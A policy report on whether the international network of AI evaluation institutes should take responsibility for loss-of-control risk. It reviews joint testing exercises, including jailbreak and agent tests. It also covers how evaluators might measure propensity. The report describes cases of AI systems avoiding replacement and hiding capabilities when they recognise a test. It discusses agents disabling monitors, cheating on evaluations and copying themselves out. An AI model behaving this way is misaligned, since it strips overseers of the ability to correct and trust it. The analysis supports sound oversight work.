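# Giving the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a mandate for loss-of-control risk

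## The Network, its members and its mission

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or "the Network") is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that test advanced AI systems and work on better ways of testing them. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and gave it its present name in December 2025. It is a forum and was not established by a treaty. A mandate for loss of control would be a written text making the Network responsible for the danger that AI systems come to operate outside human control. The Network's founding texts do not give it that responsibility. In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies mentioned both the danger and the Network in a single commitment of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026),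 which the Dutch government published, but they did not make the Network responsible for it.

Most of the members are AI safety institutes, which are state-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems. Evaluating a system means testing what it can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. The UK set up the first such institute in November 2023, and the United States created its own the same month inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

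### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Governments proposed a network before most of the institutes existed. In November 2023, the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models.

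The same governments wrote that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, in particular "to prevent misuse and issues of control". They therefore treated control and misuse as the two main sources of frontier risk, and all ten later members of the Network took part in the summit. In a separate passage, they gave the research network the purpose of supplying "the best science available for policy making and the public good", but did not instruct it to study control or any other particular subject.

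Six months later, on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met at the AI Seoul Summit and agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). They declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and listed steps their cooperation might include, including "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents", the exchange of evaluations, and the sharing of information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The list does not mention problems of control, which the same governments had named at Bletchley.

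The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not become members, and Kenya joined without having signed. The membership has not changed since.

| Member | Body | Start of that body |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | November 2025 (announcement) |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 |
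| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | May 2024 |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 |
| Kenya | No details of an institute when it agreed to join | – |
| Republic of Korea | AI safety institute within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
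| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 (before that, the Digital Trust Centre) |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AI Safety Institute until February 2025) | November 2023 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within NIST | November 2023 |

The ten members are an uneven group. France and Australia had no dedicated institute on the day of the launch. The EU's AI Office is a regulator as well as a technical body, because it enforces part of the EU's AI Act. The American member began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took the name CAISSI in October 2026. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described it as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped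 publishing its research.

### The mission statement

The founding document is a short mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued at the launch. In it, the members call the Network "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and name four areas where they intend to work together first.

On research, the members plan to work with the wider scientific community to advance the study of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems, and to share the most relevant results. On testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, which may include joint testing exercises (the members have since run several) and sharing the results of domestic tests. Guidance means developing shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. Inclusion means sharing information and technical tools with countries in all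 regions and at all levels of development, so that more of them can take part in the science.

Each of these plans is qualified. The members will share research and test results "as appropriate", and they will seek common interpretations and engage other countries "where appropriate". The document says they "plan", "intend" and "hope" to do these things. Such language is ordinary in a document that officials can agree on without asking their parliaments, and it means that a member could share nothing in a given year without breaking any commitment.

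The phrase "in line with our mandates" sets a firmer limit, since it keeps the joint work within the mandate each government has given its own institute. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, for instance, NIST directs the American member to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" when it evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security. Loss of control is not among the examples, although "such as" allows for some others.

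The mission statement mentions neither misalignment nor loss of control. It uses the word "alignment" once, to mean agreement among the institutes about how to do research and testing. The members named no other specific danger either, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the omission does not show that they deliberately excluded loss of control. They wrote only of "risks posed by advanced AI systems" and "potential global risks", which are broad enough to include it. They also introduced the four areas "as a first step", so an addition would not contradict the text. Incident monitoring is a clearer omission, because governments had listed it in Seoul six months earlier and the signatories, who had that list, did not carry it over.

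### A new name and a coordinator

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a major academic conference on AI, and confirmed the name change. The UK government announced it on 9 December in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. According to the announcement, the members had committed to "re-double their shared focus on the science of AI measurement and evaluations", and the new name reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the Network's mission as making trust the foundation of progress. Adam Beaumont, interim director of the UK institute, said it would concentrate on helping partners develop rigorous, practical ways to test advanced AI.

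The trade news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The UK's announcement uses "safety" only in the Network's old name and never uses "risk". Still, the announcement contained no new mission statement, and a body that studies measurement can measure dangerous things. The change shows that the members wanted to emphasize reliable testing as a basis for public trust and wider use of AI.

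Their work since then fits that description. In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement on how to run an evaluation, which the UK institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their objectives, make their results reproducible and report uncertainty. One question they left open was whether evaluations should use "risk models" at all, meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. This matters for a loss-of-control mandate, under which evaluators would start from a harm and then work out which measurements bear on it. The members had not settled whether evaluators should work in that order.

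The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best practice document, a guide for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the next priority as agentic capabilities, meaning the capabilities of AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This is the item on the Network's published agenda closest to loss of control, though evaluators can study how well an agent performs without asking whether anyone could stop it.

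The December 2025 announcement also made the UK "Network Coordinator", meaning a member that organises the common work with its own staff. The UK has not taken on the role of a secretariat, which would have permanent staff who serve the whole Network and answer to all its members. UK AISI said that the UK holds the role of coordinator "in 2026", which leaves open who will hold it afterwards.

Members also differ on what the Network is for. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network and said the American aim in it was practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British account, issued the same month, is about shared methods and confident adoption.

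### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer steer or stop the system. Either can occur without the other. If a company finds that its chatbot flatters users in a way nobody wanted and withdraws it the same afternoon, the chatbot was misaligned but the company never lost control of it. Conversely, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that a larger arrangement can become hazardous if the controls around it are poor, even when every AI in it operates exactly as trained.

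The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has defined loss of control in two ways. In the 2025 edition, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, it is a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), the final condition is instead that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If people could stop a runaway system only by shutting down data centres across a whole continent, they would have a clear path to regaining control, so the 2025 wording would arguably not apply. The 2026 wording would apply, because taking that path would be extremely costly.

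The second definition is in the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources of this risk, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

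If an agent copies itself to an outside server and engineers need three days to find and delete the copy, the event falls within the Code's definition, because nobody could reliably shut the copy down during that time. It falls outside the Report's definition, in the 2026 wording, because recovery was neither impossible nor extremely costly. A responsible body could therefore expect a regular supply of cases under the Code's definition, but under the Report's it might have none to examine until a catastrophe was under way, and would have to work from forecasts and warning signs.

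Looser usage creates the opposite problem. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date" and thought it covered a "very wide spectrum". On the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails counts as loss of control, and ten small institutes could not follow up every such event. *Signals in the Noise* also cites a third definition, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, which depends on whether the human operator can still prevent unintended outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. The think tank pairs this definition with warning levels from 0 to 5, which treat loss of control as a matter of degree.

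Barrett and colleagues take from the International AI Safety Report a distinction between active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that undermine human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Researchers can test for the active kind in a laboratory, but they would find little of the passive kind there, because it develops in offices and ministries as people come to rely on a system's output without checking it.

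The Code's definition looks more workable for a body that focuses on measurement, because an evaluator can test whether operators are able to direct, modify or shut down a particular model. The Report's definition requires a judgement about how difficult recovery would be in a situation that has not yet arisen. However, it covers several systems acting together, while the Code's refers to a single model. It also has some standing with the Network's members, because most of their governments declared in the Seoul Statement of Intent that they meant to use the Report to guide their policies. The Code has some standing too, since the AI Office belongs to the Network.

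### What it means to assign a risk

Assigning a risk to a body means writing down what the body must do about it and to whom it answers if it fails. California's Senate Bill 53 is an example from outside the Network. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes the law as including loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier AI developers should identify, respond to and report. Because the danger, the responsible party and the required action are written down, a regulator or a court can check a company's conduct against the requirements.

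The Network has nothing comparable for any risk. Its members are free to study loss of control, because research on the risks of advanced AI is the first of their four areas, but they have no duty to do so. If a year passed without joint work on the subject, nobody could cite the founding texts to ask the Network for an explanation.

A mandate for the Network would also differ from the national "mandates" in the mission statement, which are what each institute's own government allows and expects it to do. "Remit" is a clearer word for these. A joint text cannot by itself widen any of the ten remits. If a government has told its institute to keep to cyber and biological risks, the institute will need new instructions from that government before it can take on much more.

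Such a mandate could be modest or far-reaching. A naming mandate would add loss of control to the listed areas of work and leave everything else, including the qualifiers, unchanged. A coordinating mandate would require the Network to assess the risk regularly, classify incidents and circulate reports of them, and convene its members. A binding mandate would let the Network impose requirements on states or developers, such as access to a model before its release, but governments would have to conclude a treaty or pass national laws to make this possible.

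## How much of the Network's joint work concerns loss of control

By July 2026 the Network had published the results of three joint testing exercises, a statement on risk assessment and a guide for evaluators, and several members had written papers on methods. None of the joint documents focuses on loss of control, but some of the tests measured skills that a system would need to escape human control. How useful these tests are depends on what evaluators need to learn about this risk.

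### Capability and propensity

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for AI safety that more than 100 people had discussed at a conference in Singapore that April. It splits the assessment of loss of control into two questions. The first is which "control-undermining capabilities" a system has, such as planning and acting autonomously, evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks and doing AI research. The second is the system's propensity, meaning how often, and why, it uses these capabilities against its developers' wishes.

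An agent's capabilities are what it is able to do, such as switching off the log that records its actions. If it switches off the log in one run out of a thousand, without being asked, because the log slows its task down, its propensity to do so under those conditions is one in a thousand. An evaluator needs to know the capability to tell how bad trouble could get and the propensity to tell how likely it is.

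In mid-2025, Song and colleagues judged that AI systems were not capable enough for a loss of control to occur, but developers have since replaced those systems. They also reported that systems had used their limited capabilities in some scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced, and that evaluators' tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

Ten people from the institutes of six Network members (France, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the EU) contributed to *The Singapore Consensus*, and five of them also worked on the Network's third testing exercise. They contributed as individuals, so the document does not commit their institutes. Their involvement suggests that a lack of people who understand loss of control is not the reason the Network has given it limited attention.

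### What the three exercises tested

| Exercise | Lead | Systems | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14 (multilingual questions only) |
| February 2025, safeguards | Singapore, Japan | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property or jailbreaks | 10 |
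| February 2025, cybersecurity | UK ran the tests | Mistral Large | Cybench and a French benchmark | English, with Japanese and Korean translations |
| July 2025, leakage and fraud | Singapore | Two unnamed models working as agents | 156 tasks per language | 9 |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | UK | Two unnamed open models working as agents | 40 Cybench and 79 Intercode tasks | Not compared |

The members used the first exercise to try out their methods, not to produce "safety-oriented results", according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran one of Meta's open models on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. On the mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the US 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the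 gap to differences in how they extracted answers and how long an output they allowed. After they corrected for this, Singapore's figure was 96.2%.

On reading comprehension, scores ranged from 73.3 in the UK to 82.7 in the US, where the team had put more work into its instructions to the model. None of this concerned loss of control, but if three competent institutes can differ by nine points on the same model and the same public test, they would need to agree on methods before comparing findings about anything more dangerous.

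Most of the February 2025 exercise concerned misuse. The members translated about 6,000 prompts and checked whether the two models would help with tasks such as violent crime or tax evasion. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of them.

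In tests of this kind, the danger comes from the user, and a model fails by obeying too readily. An evaluator of loss of control looks for nearly the opposite, a system that acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it. One finding from the exercise applies to both. The members had another AI model grade the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Evaluators who search thousands of runs for rare misbehaviour will probably have to rely on automated graders, so such errors matter for loss-of-control testing too.

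#### Cybersecurity

Hacking is the one item on Song and colleagues' list that the exercises tested directly. According to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the UK collected 800 samples from Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and 130,000 on a benchmark that France had built. The paper gives no success rates for these tests.

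The third exercise, which the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced that July, was much more detailed. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran two open models on Cybench and on an easier set called Intercode, with ten attempts per task. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the results. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that most of the settings made little difference and that the choice of benchmark made the most. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, brought almost no additional successes.

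Model E got stuck repeating itself and used up its allowance on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, while Model F explicitly gave up or stopped in about 40% of its failed runs. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, occurred in 13% of Model E's failures on Intercode and 40% of Model F's, so the scores may understate what both models could do.

Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model performed worse at higher temperature, a setting that makes output more random. They name Model E in their results but Model F in their summary. The detailed figures support the results section, since Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39.1% between the lowest and the highest temperature.

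These findings are useful for measuring an agent's hacking skills, which bear on loss of control because a system might use them to break out of its environment. But the findings concern two open models from 2025, so we can infer little from them about the strongest systems of 2026. The agents were also told to hack, and the tests were not designed to show whether an agent would hack when its operators had asked for something else.

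#### Agents with harmless instructions

The other half of the third exercise came closer to measuring propensity. Singapore gave two models simulated tools, such as email and file access, and set them tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction from an attacker. In the rest, no one intended harm. For example, a user might ask the model to publish the posts stored in a file, one of which contained a password.

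One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. Seah and colleagues noted that even the models' results in their best languages, about 57% and 35%, were lower than the result for the weakest category in the earlier exercise with chat models, although the two exercises are not strictly comparable.

In the tasks with no malicious actor, any harm is the agent's own doing, as it is when a system escapes control. But an agent that publishes a password is being careless, and the tasks gave it no opportunity to evade oversight or resist correction. The results are also hard to interpret as a measure of propensity, because the members scored an agent that couldn't operate its tools, or that refused a harmless request, as failing in the same way as one that leaked the password. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

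The Canadian institute's analysis of the Farsi results shows the opposite problem. On the tasks involving sensitive information, one model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English, which looks like safer behaviour. When the team read the runs, it found that the agents often started the harmful action in Farsi too but were less able to finish it. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved in the language. Similarly, in a test for loss of control, a low rate of attempts to get round a monitor might only mean that the system was not yet able to.

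The US did not take part in this exercise, but the Australian Government listed it as attending the July 2025 meeting where the Network presented the work. The testers also used an American implementation of Cybench.

### A statement that allows for joint risk assessment

None of the three exercises was a risk assessment. In February 2025 the members warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was safe, and in the third exercise they described test results as secondary to method. But the members had addressed risk assessment at the Network's launch, when they issued the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). The European Commission reported that the EU's AI Office had coordinated the statement with the UK.

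In the statement they agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Some of these terms are vague, but the text under them is more specific. Assessors can choose which risks to look at first based on their severity and likelihood. They can decide in advance how much risk is tolerable and describe scenarios in which a system would reach that limit. They should repeat the assessment regularly, during development as well as before and after release, and consider how a system interacts with others already in use.

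This text could serve, almost unchanged, as a starting point for assessing loss of control. The members also wrote that their work "may involve conducting joint risk assessments". They did not name loss of control or any other specific danger, and each member remained free to adapt assessments to its own domestic framework.

The members now look less certain about how testing should relate to risk than they did in 2024, when they wrote that an estimate of risk should map to the impact the system could have once people used it. By February 2026, as the previous section described, they could not agree on whether evaluations should use risk models. UK AISI explained that evaluators do not always set out to measure risk, for instance when they run a public benchmark. This is a fair point, and it is compatible with the 2024 position because a risk assessor can draw on tests that someone else ran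 for another purpose. But someone other than the evaluator then has to work out what a test score implies about loss of control.

The Network has chosen a specific risk for joint research before. According to NIST's launch fact sheet, the Network announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images and sound. In July 2025 Australia and Canada led a research agenda on managing the risks of such content. The members needed no special mandate to do this, and they chose a subject on which they could agree.

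### Why benchmark methods help more with capability

The Network's first best practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, who test systems that other organisations have built. It explains how to choose an existing benchmark, run it and look for errors, and deals mostly with tests of capability. It excludes propensity evaluations, tests of agents, adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results. The members wrote that they "may" cover these areas in later publications.

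The choice of subject partly reflects the American institute's influence. The guide builds on a NIST document about automated benchmarks, and CAISI (2026) had said that the consensus at the San Diego meeting reflected many of its own efforts, including a draft of that document. Automated tests are also a sensible place to begin, since the members expect new evaluators to start with them.

Much of the guide covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at the level the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator tries different instructions and settings on one part of the test data and keeps a separate part, typically 20–30% of the items, for the final score. This approach suits questions of capability. An agent that breaks into a test server once under fair conditions has shown that it can, and good elicitation makes it less likely that a failure was due to a poor prompt.

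The same approach does not work for measuring propensity. An evaluator who keeps rewording the instructions until the agent disables its monitor learns that the agent can be led to do so, but little about what it does when left alone. Propensity also depends on the situation, because an agent that never touches its monitor during an easy task may behave differently when the monitor keeps it from reaching its goal. Even with a shared scoring procedure, evaluators therefore have to agree on which situations are realistic before they can make claims about propensity.

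The third exercise also had far too few tasks to rule out behaviour that would be catastrophic even if it were rare. It had 156 tasks per language, which may be plenty for testing a capability that one success can prove. But suppose an agent completes 156 runs and never acts against its operators. If the runs are independent, the largest true rate *p* still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>156</sup> = 0.05, which gives a *p* of about 1.9%. An agent with that rate would act against its operators about 19,000 times in a million tasks.

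Some of the guide's advice still applies to loss-of-control testing, such as repeating trials, reporting uncertainty and reading transcripts. Its warning that automation favours whatever a machine can easily score is especially relevant, because a machine can check whether an agent stole a password more easily than it can assess why.

### Models that recognise a test

Both kinds of measurement assume that a system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Such a model could hide a capability by performing badly on purpose, or a propensity by behaving well until the test is over. An evaluator might then score the system too low on both.

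The third exercise contains a small example of the opposite error, in which a test may overstate the danger. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that carried out a request to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number, while calling the task a simulation and urging responsible use. The agent might have refused if it had thought the request was real. The researchers counted at least two such cases in English for one model and at least five for the other. Seven cases in 312 runs would hardly change the averages, but the count includes only cases in which the agents showed that they took the task for a simulation.

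In their July 2026 guide, the members ask evaluators to report any awareness of testing that a model expresses and to discuss how it affects the results. They correctly warn that a model may also recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring this unspoken awareness remains an open research problem, but they give evaluators no remedy.

More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, said it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test settings.

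### From joint methods to a joint test

Some work that members have published outside the Network's joint documents comes closer to addressing propensity. The guide refers evaluators to a NIST paper on agents that cheat in evaluations and to a joint paper by the British and American institutes on analysing logs. An agent cheats when, for example, it deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code. Nobody asked it to, which makes cheating a mild and fairly common case of the behaviour that worries people about loss of control. Song and colleagues also drew on research agendas from the UK institute and NIST. The EU has a more formal interest, since its Code of Practice names loss of control as a risk and requires developers' model evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

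The members' papers on open questions, which UK AISI summarised in July 2026, address issues that a joint test would have to deal with. Singapore's paper is about testing whole AI systems, including the tools around a model, and recommends measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. That would help an evaluator notice when an agent completed its task by getting round a restriction. France advises institutes with few resources to settle first which decision a test will inform. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), argues for openness with exceptions for sensitive material, such as cyber datasets. It also names the AI Office's Safety Unit as another contributor to the series.

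The Canadian exceptions would matter a good deal in a test for loss of control. Once evaluators publish a scenario, developers may train on it, deliberately or not, and later models may recognise it. Institutes would do better to keep their scenarios private and share them with one another, which is possible for a network of government bodies but not for a public benchmark.

The members plan to work on agentic capabilities next. But in their guide they treated agentic tests and propensity tests as separate fields, so they could write a thorough document on agentic tests without covering propensity. Even that document will be hard to write. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds more sources of variation to the result.

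The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* already leaves members free to do more joint work on loss of control, and the December 2025 decision to focus on measurement and evaluation has not changed that. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* called the decision a "change in mandate", but the UK government called it only a "re-focus". Measuring how often agents disable their monitors, for example, would fit within the new focus.

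A mandate that names loss of control would therefore allow the members, at least as a group, to do little that they are not already allowed to do. They have not yet agreed on a set of situations in which to observe agents that nobody has told to misbehave, how many runs would be enough, or what rate of misbehaviour would be too high.

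## What each member institute may and may not do

A joint test for loss of control would have to rely on the powers that ten governments have given their own institutes, which differ widely. The European Commission's AI Office can order a developer to hand over documents and fine it if it refuses, while most other members can only request them.

In the table, "government decision" means that ministers or officials set up the body without a dedicated law. "General" means that its stated purpose is the safety or evaluation of AI as a whole.

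| Member | Host | Legal basis | Money or staff | Power to compel developers | Loss of control in its stated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision | A$29.9 million over four years | None | General |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | None | General |
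| European Union | European Commission, technology department | Commission decision and AI Act | More than 125 staff (2025) | Yes, over providers of general-purpose models | Yes, through the Code of Practice |
| France | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision, no separate legal entity | Staff of existing public bodies | None | General |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | About 23 staff | None | General |
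| Kenya | Not announced | – | – | – | – |
| Republic of Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | AI Basic Act | 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff (planned) | None of its own | Yes, named at its launch |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University, with the state's media and technology regulator | Designation of an existing centre | S$10 million a year | None | General |
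| United Kingdom | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Government decision | About US$80 million a year | None | Yes, as research |
| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Government decision | US$10 million a year | None | Not among its listed examples |

### Institutes without powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that had a clear safety mandate, ran evaluations and lacked regulatory powers. It also reports criticism that the institutes specialised too narrowly and may duplicate the work of existing organisations. The British and American governments have since changed their institutes' purposes, but neither has given its institute the power to compel a developer to do anything.

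South Korea comes closest to an exception. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute, which protects it from being quietly closed by a minister. But the science ministry holds the power to investigate companies. If a developer refused to show the institute its records, the institute would have to persuade the ministry to act.

Most of the budgets are small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK. Spread evenly over the years it covers, Australia's funding comes to about A$7.5 million a year and Canada's to C$10 million. A joint test that needed five engineers from each member for six months would take more than a fifth of the Japanese institute's staff off other work.

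An institute's host also affects what it can do, though less visibly. The British and French bodies are close to their heads of government, so they can probably get a warning to the right minister quickly. Singapore's institute is part of a university, which suits research but makes it an awkward place to keep another government's confidential incident reports. The Australian and Canadian institutes belong to departments that also promote industry.

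### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and most agents. It has been able to use its full powers over their developers since August 2026.

Suppose a developer writes in its safety documents that a model never tampers with the software that monitors it. The office can request the records behind this claim. If the records are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the model or its source code. If the evaluation reveals a serious systemic risk, the office can request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

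The Act defines a systemic risk as a danger that comes with the most capable models and could cause harm across the Union. The Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of four such risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. Companies covered by the Code must therefore assess and mitigate this risk, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) explained in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. But the Act itself requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that does not sign must satisfy the office in some other way.

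On paper, the Network already has a member with a mandate covering loss of control and the powers to enforce it. But those powers cover models on the European market, and much of the trouble in 2026 came from models that developers were still testing. The Act does not clearly cover a model that a company uses only internally. The office could ask a developer how it manages the risks of a released model, and the answer might reveal something about the company's unreleased models, but only indirectly.

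The Act's reporting duty also has a high threshold. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the office, and the Act defines these by the resulting harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that escapes its test environment but does little afterwards may not qualify, although an evaluator of loss of control would want to know about it. The office can still ask for information about such an event if it learns of it another way.

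The office could therefore give the Network a good deal of information about released models and occasional reports of serious harm. It would be less able to collect reports of near misses inside the laboratories.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute has none of these powers, but it can see some models earlier. By February 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. In one case its testers found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the company fixed them before launch. The company had its own reasons to fix them, so a legal order would probably have added little.

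In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the government's decision to rename the institute at the Munich Security Conference and said the institute would concentrate on AI risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took this to mean that the institute would leave subjects such as algorithmic bias and freedom of speech to others.

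Loss of control was not among Kyle's examples, but the institute kept studying it. Two months later it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an agent can acquire money and computing power, copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keep the copy running elsewhere. The institute's general aim is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to cover this work. In July 2026 a government reorganisation abolished the technology department and moved the institute to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

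The institute's dependence on developers' goodwill matters more for loss-of-control risk than for biological weapons. A developer can usually patch a weak safeguard against biological weapons within weeks, but it may have no reliable fix for a model that sometimes disables its monitor, and may face a long delay. A company that expects testers to find such behavior has a reason to shorten the testing period, offer a less capable version of the model, or postpone the tests until after launch. The institute can object, but it can't order the company to do otherwise.

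After an incident, the institute can likewise ask for the logs of an agent that broke out of a test environment, but it has no right to them. Its access can also depend on the US government, which for a time asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release.

Even so, the institute probably has more to offer a joint effort on loss of control than any other member except the AI Office. It has money, experience of the subject and access to models before release, but it could not promise the other members that it would still have that access next year.

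### The American institute and its new purpose

The US Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would test American and foreign systems for security risks and help industry write voluntary standards.

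The US institute became CAISSI in October 2026, after President Trump told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST lists much the same tasks for it as in 2025. It is the industry's main contact in the government for testing, and it studies foreign systems for back doors and other hidden behaviour. It also represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That last task puts it in an odd position inside the Network, because another member enforces the kind of regulation it may be expected to resist.

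Both renamed institutes received open-ended lists of security risks that left out loss of control, so the wording of a remit determines less than one might expect. The two institutes fared quite differently afterwards. The American institute's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed.

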